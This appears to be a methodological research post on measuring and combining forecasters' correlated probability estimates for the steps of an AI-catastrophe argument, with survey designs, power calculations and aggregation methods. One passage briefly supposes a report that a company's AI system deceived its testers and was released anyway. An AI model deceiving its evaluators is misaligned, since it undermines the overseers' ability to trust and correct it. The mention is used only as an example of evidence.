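People can't adjust their answers to fit a conclusion if they don't know what the conclusion is. A researcher could randomly assign half the forecasters to estimate all six steps at once, under a heading about AI catastrophe. The other half would estimate one step a month, among questions about batteries and vaccines, and would never be asked for an overall probability of catastrophe. If the steps were much less correlated in the second group, the first group was probably fitting its answers to an overall probability, or to an impression that lasted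 for one sitting.

Alternatively, each person could answer only one step. The researcher couldn't then calculate correlations between steps, but could ask for everyone's overall view of AI some weeks earlier and see how well it predicted the single answer. If it predicted answers to the same step much better among people who answered all six, those people were probably fitting their answers to their overall view.

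*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used something like this second arrangement but did not divide people at random. Experts rated the severity and likelihood of only the risks in which they had expertise. All of them then saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most over the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 8th among these concerns but only 20th in the specialists' ratings of severity. This may mean that people judge risks outside their field by how easily those risks come to mind, but specialists in overreliance also differ from specialists in cyberattacks in many other ways.

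If the steps are separated, people answering a later one may forget what they are supposed to assume, which would make their answers noisier and weaken the correlations. Suppose that people's two answers to the same question correlate at 0.9 when they answer everything together, but at 0.6 when the steps are months apart. The added noise alone would then lower a correlation of 0.40 between two different steps to about 0.27. Some forecasters in each half therefore need to answer the same question twice, to measure this noise. Separating the steps also can't hide the conclusion from people who know Carlsmith's report, or from anyone who reads a question about humanity losing power for ever.

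### Give evidence about one step

If forecasters' estimates come from a causal model, that model should predict how they respond to news. In the two-step model, if a study triples the odds that alignment is very hard, Dan's estimate for A should rise from 32% to 46%, and his estimate for B from 50% to 65%. Clara was already nearly sure of H given A, so her estimate for B should rise only from 76% to 79%. Neither should change their estimate for any step that doesn't depend on H.

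If the news worsened Dan's overall impression of AI, we'd expect him to raise his estimate for that unrelated step as well. If he wanted to keep his original total of 16%, he would have to cut his estimate for B to 35% to offset his higher estimate for A. That cut would be hard to explain as an honest response to the study, so this test is better than most at detecting someone who works backwards from a total.

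The researcher needs to record the forecaster's model before giving the evidence, because it is easy to invent a model afterwards that fits whatever happened. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*. They asked more than 10,000 American households and 100 academic experts to explain economic events in their own words, and drew each explanation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. People's explanations also shaped how they interpreted new information. A similar diagram for each AI forecaster would show which steps the evidence ought to affect.

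The closest test on AI risk measured too few beliefs to tell the explanations apart. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, followed by a discussion with Kestin and audience questions. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers they could match, the average probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

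Besides this probability, Kestin and Soares asked how confident people were in it and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. All three measures rose on average, and people who raised their probability also tended to become more confident. But the study had no questions about timelines, alignment or society's response, so we can't tell whether the event changed one of those beliefs or all of them. It also had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. A better version would add a question about each step and give a random half of the audience a talk about something else.

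Even carefully chosen evidence may be relevant to several steps. A report that a company's system deceived its testers is evidence about alignment, but if the company released the system anyway, the report is also evidence about institutions. A forecaster who raised both estimates would seem to show a halo effect, even though the reasoning was sound.

### Change people's mood or incentives

Researchers could show some forecasters a sad film unrelated to technology and others a cheerful one, then ask everyone for their estimates of the steps. They should compare the two groups' average estimates, not the correlations within each group. The films must not contain information about how the world works. For example, a film about a badly managed flood would be a poor choice because it gives viewers a reason to doubt governments.

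If the sad film raised every estimate, we would know that mood can affect estimates, but not that it explains disagreements between forecasters that have lasted ten years. If the film had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret unless the researchers had also asked people how they felt, because the film may not have made anyone sad.

Incentives are harder to vary, because forecasters can't be rewarded after human extinction for having predicted it. Andre and colleagues offered a random group of households 50 cents if one of their answers came close to the experts' average. These households spent about 40 seconds longer on the questions, but overall they were no more likely to get the direction right. The offer seems to have made them try harder, but it wouldn't remove a motive such as wanting to agree with one's friends.

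For AI, it would be more useful to vary who sees the answers. Researchers could tell half the forecasters that their estimates will stay anonymous, and the other half that colleagues will see their estimates and names. If people lower their estimates to avoid sounding like cranks, the named estimates should be lower. The main difficulty is that people may also think harder when colleagues will see their answers, so the researchers should record how long everyone takes and ask both groups for written reasons.

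### Wait for the answers

Researchers can see which way forecasters lean by checking the direction of their errors as well as the size. A pessimist should overestimate the chance of a fatal AI-assisted attack and underestimate the chance that an AI-designed drug wins approval. Someone who overestimates the speed of progress may overestimate both. The overall accuracy scores from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can't distinguish these patterns.

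The main problem is that the events also share causes. If AI improves faster than expected for one reason, forecasters who expected slow progress will be wrong about benchmarks, spending and mathematics together. A single surprise could therefore make a forecaster look very good or very bad. Suppose the errors on any two of the tournament's 38 scored questions correlate at 0.2. The 38 questions would then provide as much information about a forecaster's average error as about 38 / (1 + 37 × 0.2), or 4.5, independent questions.

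People who are right about 2030 may also be wrong about 2100, because the later steps involve systems and institutions that don't yet exist.

### Why a single factor isn't enough

An analyst with a large set of step estimates could run a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations. If every pair of the first five steps correlated at 0.26, the strongest common component would account for 41% of the variation in standardised estimates. That would not justify labelling the component "doom", because disagreement about H, a bad impression of AI, temperament and a habit of giving high numbers could all produce the same correlations and therefore the same component.

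The consumers' "sentiment" factor shows how such a name can mislead. The factor behaves just like optimism, but Kamdar and Ray can explain it without moods. In their model, learning about the economy takes effort, and people who depend on wages learn most about the shocks that hurt them most, which are the ones that raise prices and lower output. They therefore come to expect rising prices and bad times together. The model may be wrong, but the factor analysis alone can't rule it out.

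Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a more demanding kind of evidence in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A psychological test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. They argued that researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. The table illustrates this approach with invented figures for two of Carlsmith's steps. Forecasters first answer in percentages, then later say whether each step is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from various urns.

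| | Incentives, percentage | Disempowerment, percentage | Incentives, urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment, percentage | 0.40 | | |
| Incentives, urns | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| Disempowerment, urns | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The two measures of the same step should correlate substantially, as they do here at 0.60. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different steps measured in different ways (0.10) and between different steps measured in the same way (0.40). Finally, the steps should show the same pattern of correlations with each method. In this example, two steps correlate at 0.40 within one method but only 0.10 across methods, so most of the apparent link between them comes from how people use the answer format.

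Real data are often much worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A reader who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

For AI forecasts, this approach is good at detecting response style but less good at detecting a halo effect. If a person thinks AI is terrible, that impression will influence their answers in both percentages and urns, so both methods will show the steps as correlated. Campbell and Fiske say that independence between methods is a matter of degree, and the useful second method here would be one less easily influenced by the impression. For example, judges who didn't know a forecaster's estimates could read that person's reasons for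 one step at a time and say what probability those reasons support. Modern statistical versions of the matrix also have problems. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a proposal to update the framework 65 years on, lists models that fail to converge on a solution and unclear distinctions between traits and methods.

### How many forecasters are enough?

The number of people needed depends on how strong a correlation the researcher wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

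n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. If r is 0.3, z is about 0.31 and n is 85.

| True correlation | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 |
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 30 |

Carlsmith's eleven complete sets of estimates give about a 14% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and the 20 superforecasters give about 25%. A sample of 85 people is enough to test one pair of steps, but testing all ten pairs of the first five steps, correcting for multiple comparisons, takes about 142 people. If people understand the questions differently each time they answer, and their repeated answers therefore correlate at only 0.6, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.18, and detecting it will take about 240 people.

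Several of the tests compare two groups, which requires more people. It takes about 167 people in each group to detect that a correlation is 0.3 when people see all the steps together but zero when they see them apart. If a mood experiment raises estimates by 0.3 standard deviations, detecting the rise takes about 175 in each. If a gap or correlation is predicted to disappear, a result that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that it has. An observed correlation of zero among 85 people is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2 in either direction.

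### Data that already exist

Some of this work doesn't need new volunteers, because the Forecasting Research Institute has published anonymised data from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For the 89 superforecasters and the 80 experts separately, an analyst could calculate the correlation between AI and nuclear war estimates, which the institute's announcement didn't give. Each group is about large enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation disappeared within both groups, the way the institute recruited them would probably explain the correlation in the combined sample.

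The adversarial collaboration's individual forecasts are also public, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data file. It lists each participant's alias, whether they were sceptical or concerned, and their conditional forecasts for each crux. These forecasts show how a person expects to respond to news, which ordinary step estimates don't. An analyst could check whether people who expect a test for dangerous abilities to change their minds expect the same of unrelated cruxes. If each person expects to respond strongly to a few connected cruxes and hardly at all to the rest, a belief about causes would be a better explanation than a single general impression.

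With only 22 participants, the data can reliably reveal only correlations of about 0.57 or more. Combining the two sides would also be a mistake, since the Forecasting Research Institute chose them because they disagreed. If the sides were three standard deviations apart on each of two otherwise unrelated questions, the correlation across all 22 people would be about 0.69. Analysing each side separately avoids this but leaves only 11 people in each analysis. Assuming the answer to a short-term crux also does not hold constant a deep driver such as the difficulty of alignment. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* mentions a related project that might come closer to doing so, by using experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities.

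Unlike a single survey, a repeated survey shows how each person's answers change. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes anything about the person that stays the same, including temperament and a steady habit of giving high numbers. If people who shorten their timelines also raise their estimates of disempowerment, a fixed disposition can't be the reason. When Kamdar and Ray used only changes in the beliefs of consumers who had answered twice, the two-point gap in inflation forecasts fell to about 0.7 points. Stable differences between people may therefore account for much of the original gap, although random errors in the answers also tend to shrink gaps measured this way.

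The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could support the same analysis. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes the survey questions and the results for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, which asked about AI systems speeding up AI development. A sudden acceleration could plausibly affect several steps at once, because it would bring dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe. An analyst could test whether people's answers in that wave predicted their estimates of catastrophe in the ninth wave, and whether any link remained after controlling for their answers about benefits in the tenth.

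But asking the experts about risk only once can't show whether their estimates of risk moved when their timelines did. The same people have to answer both questions at least twice. Changes in the panel's medians aren't enough, because half the experts could become more worried as their timelines shortened while the other half became less worried as theirs lengthened, leaving both medians unchanged. It would be best to repeat a short set of questions every few months, covering timelines, alignment, society's response, a couple of unrelated dangers and some good news. Even then, a link between the changes could come from a passing mood or from news that affected both answers, so researchers would also need to ask the experts what had changed their minds.

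## How should correlated step estimates be combined?

Until somebody runs such tests, anyone who wants a single probability from a group of forecasters must combine correlated estimates without knowing what causes the correlation. The choice of method can nearly double the resulting probability.

Ten people, counting Carlsmith himself, gave a number for all six of his steps. One way to combine their estimates is to average each step across the ten people and multiply the averages:

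62.2% × 68.5% × 51.0% × 58.3% × 52.0% × 84.9% = 5.6%.

The other method is to multiply each person's own six estimates and average the ten totals, which gives 10.6%. Kokotajlo's total of 44% and Lifland's of 30% account for about 70% of that figure. Without those two, the two methods give 3.0% and 4.0%, respectively. With all ten people plus Soares, using his rough figures for the six steps, they give 7.4% and 15.9%.

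### Why the two answers differ

Let a and b be one person's estimates for two steps, and ā and b̄ the group's averages. The covariance of the two steps is the average, across people, of (a − ā)(b − b̄). It always has the same sign as the correlation. Multiplying out the brackets gives

ab − a × b̄ − ā × b + ā × b̄.

When we average this over the group, each of the two middle terms becomes −ā × b̄, and one of them cancels the last term. Therefore

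average of ab = ā × b̄ + covariance.

Clara and Dan, who disagree only about whether alignment is very hard (H), are a small example of this. Multiplying their average estimates for A (50%) and B (63.2%) gives 31.6%, but averaging their own totals (52% and 16%) gives 34%. The difference of 2.4 percentage points is the covariance between their estimates for A and B.

Six steps form fifteen pairs, plus further terms for three or more steps at once, so moderate covariances can add up to a large gap.

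### When to keep each person's estimates together

If we think Clara and Dan are equally likely to be right about H, we should give H a 50% chance, halfway between her 80% and his 20%. A and B both happen with probability 64% if H holds and 4% if it doesn't, so our total should be 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 4%, or 34%, which is the average of Clara's and Dan's totals.

Averaging each step gives too low an answer here because it ignores what we would learn if A happened. Clara gave A 68% and Dan gave it 32%, so if A happens, we should give her view 68% of the weight and his 32%. Our estimate for B should then be 0.68 × 76.5% + 0.32 × 50%, or 68%. Multiplying that by the average estimate for A, 50%, again gives 34%.

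The same reweighting is implicit in the reviewers' 10.6%.

| Step | Simple average | Average weighted by success on earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Incentives | 68.5% | 65.8% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 51.0% | 58.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | 58.3% | 66.0% |
| Disempowerment | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| Catastrophe | 84.9% | 94.0% |

Kokotajlo starts with a tenth of the weight. If the first five steps all happen, he has 39% of it and Lifland has 28%, because they thought that sequence much more likely than most of the others did. Shifting weight this way makes sense if each person's estimates reflect a coherent view of how AI will develop that competes with the others' views. Averaging the estimates for each step would then combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of institutions, and might produce a view that nobody holds.

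If we keep the estimates together, we still have to decide how much initial weight each view deserves. If we halved Kokotajlo's initial weight and shared the remainder equally among the other nine, the total would fall from 10.6% to 8.7%.

### When to average each step

Now suppose that everyone would give each of six steps 50% in a neutral mood, but half the group is gloomy and says 70% for every step, while the other half is cheerful and says 30%. Averaging the estimates for each step gives 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 1.6%, the same total as in a neutral mood. Multiplying each person's estimates first gives 11.8% for the gloomy half and 0.07% for the cheerful half, which average 5.9%. The covariance comes only from their moods, and it makes the total almost four times too high.

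If the same 70% and 30% came from two rival models, each equally likely to be right, 5.9% would be the correct answer.

Moods that cancel out in log-odds may still distort an average of percentages. If a forecaster's considered estimate is 90%, and mood raises or lowers the log-odds by 1, the two answers are about 96% and 77%. They average 86%, because the same change in log-odds raises a 90% estimate less than it lowers it.

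Neither method corrects a bias that the whole group shares. Suppose the considered estimate for every step is still 50%, but half the group says 60% and the other half says 80%. Averaging each step and then multiplying gives a total of 11.8%, and averaging people's totals gives 15.4%, when the right answer is 1.6%. Correcting the bias requires evidence from outside the estimates, such as a record of the group's errors on similar questions.

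Real groups probably combine these cases. For two steps, we should add only the part of the covariance that comes from considered opinions. In the earlier halo model, the reviewers' average correlation of 0.26 could arise from considered opinions that correlate at 0.10 and a halo with a variance of 0.22. Considered opinions would then account for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.22), or 31%, of the covariance. Applying that share to the gap between 5.6% and 10.6% gives a combined estimate of about 7.2%. This is only a rough guide, because the gap isn't exactly proportional to the covariance when there are more than two steps.

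The right answer could be lower than both methods' figures. The halo model also allowed considered opinions to correlate at −0.10, with a larger halo hiding the negative relation. In that case, the same rough calculation gives about 4.3%.

### Medians and the geometric mean of odds

Forecasters often use other kinds of average, such as the geometric mean of odds, to limit the influence of extreme answers. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. To find the geometric mean for ten people, we multiply their odds, take the tenth root, and convert the result back into a probability. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives the same probability.

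| Kind of average | Average each step, then multiply | Multiply for each person, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Median | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, without Thorstad | 9.6% | 5.1% |

Taking the median of each person's total gives a lower answer than multiplying the medians for each step. The covariance formula doesn't apply to medians or geometric means, so it can't explain this gap. Most of the ten people gave a low estimate for at least one step, but not all for the same one. Garfinkel was low on Alignment Difficulty, for example, and Anon 1 on High-Impact Failures. These low estimates have little effect on the median for each step, so multiplying the medians gives a higher total than six of the ten people's own totals.

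The median of the totals would still be 4.3% if Kokotajlo's total were 99%. That is useful if we suspect his total is a mistake, but not if he might have the right model. The geometric mean of odds, by contrast, is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Removing Thorstad's total, which is about one in 4.5 million, more than triples the geometric mean.

Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members mostly have strong records of accuracy, drops the highest and lowest forecasts before taking the geometric mean of odds. Its 11 forecasters gave probabilities between 3% and 91.5% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first, and their combined figure was 25%. They forecast the whole outcome directly instead of combining estimates for each step. Applying the same procedure to the ten totals for Carlsmith's argument gives 3.8%.

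The geometric mean of odds is a sensible choice if forecasters share the same evidence and differ because of random errors in their log-odds. It is less suitable for combining rival models. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an event has a 1% or a 49% chance of happening. Over many repetitions, the event will happen 25% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Somebody who used the 9% would refuse a bet that paid $80 if the event happened and cost $20 if it didn't, although that bet gains $5 on average.

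### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*Dissolving AI Risk*, which Bates published under the name Froolow, depends heavily on these choices. It takes its method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest.

Bates used the random drawing described earlier to create 5,000 artificial forecasters, each of whom might have one respondent's view of incentives, another's view of alignment, and so on. The geometric mean of odds for the 5,000 totals was 1.6%, which became the headline figure. Multiplying the group's average for each step had given 18.7%.

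The essay's explanation is that a low estimate reduces a chain's total by more than a high one can raise it. After four steps at 60%, a fifth at 10% brings the total down to about 1.3%, and even a sixth at 100% can't raise it. This is correct, but it applies equally to a real person's estimates. Drawing each step separately at random also spreads the low answers across more forecasters. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave all 19 of the estimates below 10%, whereas at least 37% of the artificial forecasters should have such an estimate.

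Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". A reader of the essay illustrated the problem with two forecasters, one giving 10% to all six steps and the other 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's six estimates and averaging the two results gives 47%. If we instead draw each step at random from one of them, the average falls to 2.6%, because we rarely draw all six steps from the pessimist. The reader argued that differences this consistent probably come from different models of the world.

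Another reader suggested comparing the artificial forecasters with the real ones. Bates did so in the discussion of the essay, and the two arithmetic means given earlier come from that discussion.

| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Bates didn't think the difference between 2.3% and 1.6% was large enough to invalidate the approach, given how uncertain all the estimates are. But mixing the answers also cut the arithmetic mean by almost half, even if missing answers account for part of the drop.

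The table also shows that most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% has little to do with correlation. The 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of odds for each step and multiplying the results. Multiplying each respondent's own answers first, and then taking the geometric mean of odds across the totals, gives 2.3%. Random mixing accounts only for the fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. The ten estimates of Carlsmith's argument show the same effect on a smaller scale, with the combined estimate falling from 4.7% to 1.5%.

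In one of the essay's checks, Bates merged steps that might be redundant, leaving four instead of six, and the geometric mean hardly changed. Merging preserves the relation between two answers only when they belong to the same merged step, so this check can't rule out a problem with how answers in different steps are related. The headline estimate was more sensitive to extreme answers. When a reader asked about them, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of estimates for each step, and the geometric mean rose to around 7%.

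About half of the artificial forecasters had totals below 3%, and Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This treats differences of opinion as differences between possible worlds. Suppose one respondent gives alignment failure 50% because success depends on something like a coin toss. Another also says 50%, but thinks that failure is either 1% or 99% likely and doesn't know which. They give the same answer, but only the second believes that we might live in either a low-risk or a high-risk world. Researchers can't detect this difference unless they ask respondents how uncertain they are about each probability.

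### How many independent judgments are there?

People often divide a question into steps in the hope that their errors will partly cancel out. That works less well when the errors all lean the same way. As with the tournament's scored questions, six errors that correlate with each other at ρ cancel out only as well as

6 / (1 + 5ρ)

independent errors. The table assumes that each step estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, before any limit at 100%.

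| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates | Typical error in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | a factor of 1.6 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | a factor of 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | a factor of 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | a factor of 3.0 |

The correlation between estimates reflects forecasters' considered opinions as well as the correlation between their errors. But estimates based on considered opinions can also repeat the same information. If we know the model that Clara uses, we can work out from her 68% for A that she gives H an 80% chance, and then calculate all her other estimates. Her high figures for B and C are then not extra evidence that the risk is high. Anon 1, by contrast, gave 80% to Alignment Difficulty and 10% to High-Impact Failures, so their estimate for one would be a poor guide to the other.

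Errors can also be correlated between people. If ten forecasters' errors correlate at 0.3, their average is only as reliable as that of 2.7 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). Adding more such forecasters could never raise that number above 3.3. Most members of Samotsvety had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. That may well have improved their forecasts, but it also gave them a common source of error. The five who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining gave a combined estimate of 14%, compared with 25% for all 11.

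Simulation can't increase the number of independent judgments either. The 42 sets of answers that Bates collected can produce about 5.5 billion artificial forecasters, but they contain the opinions of at most 42 people.
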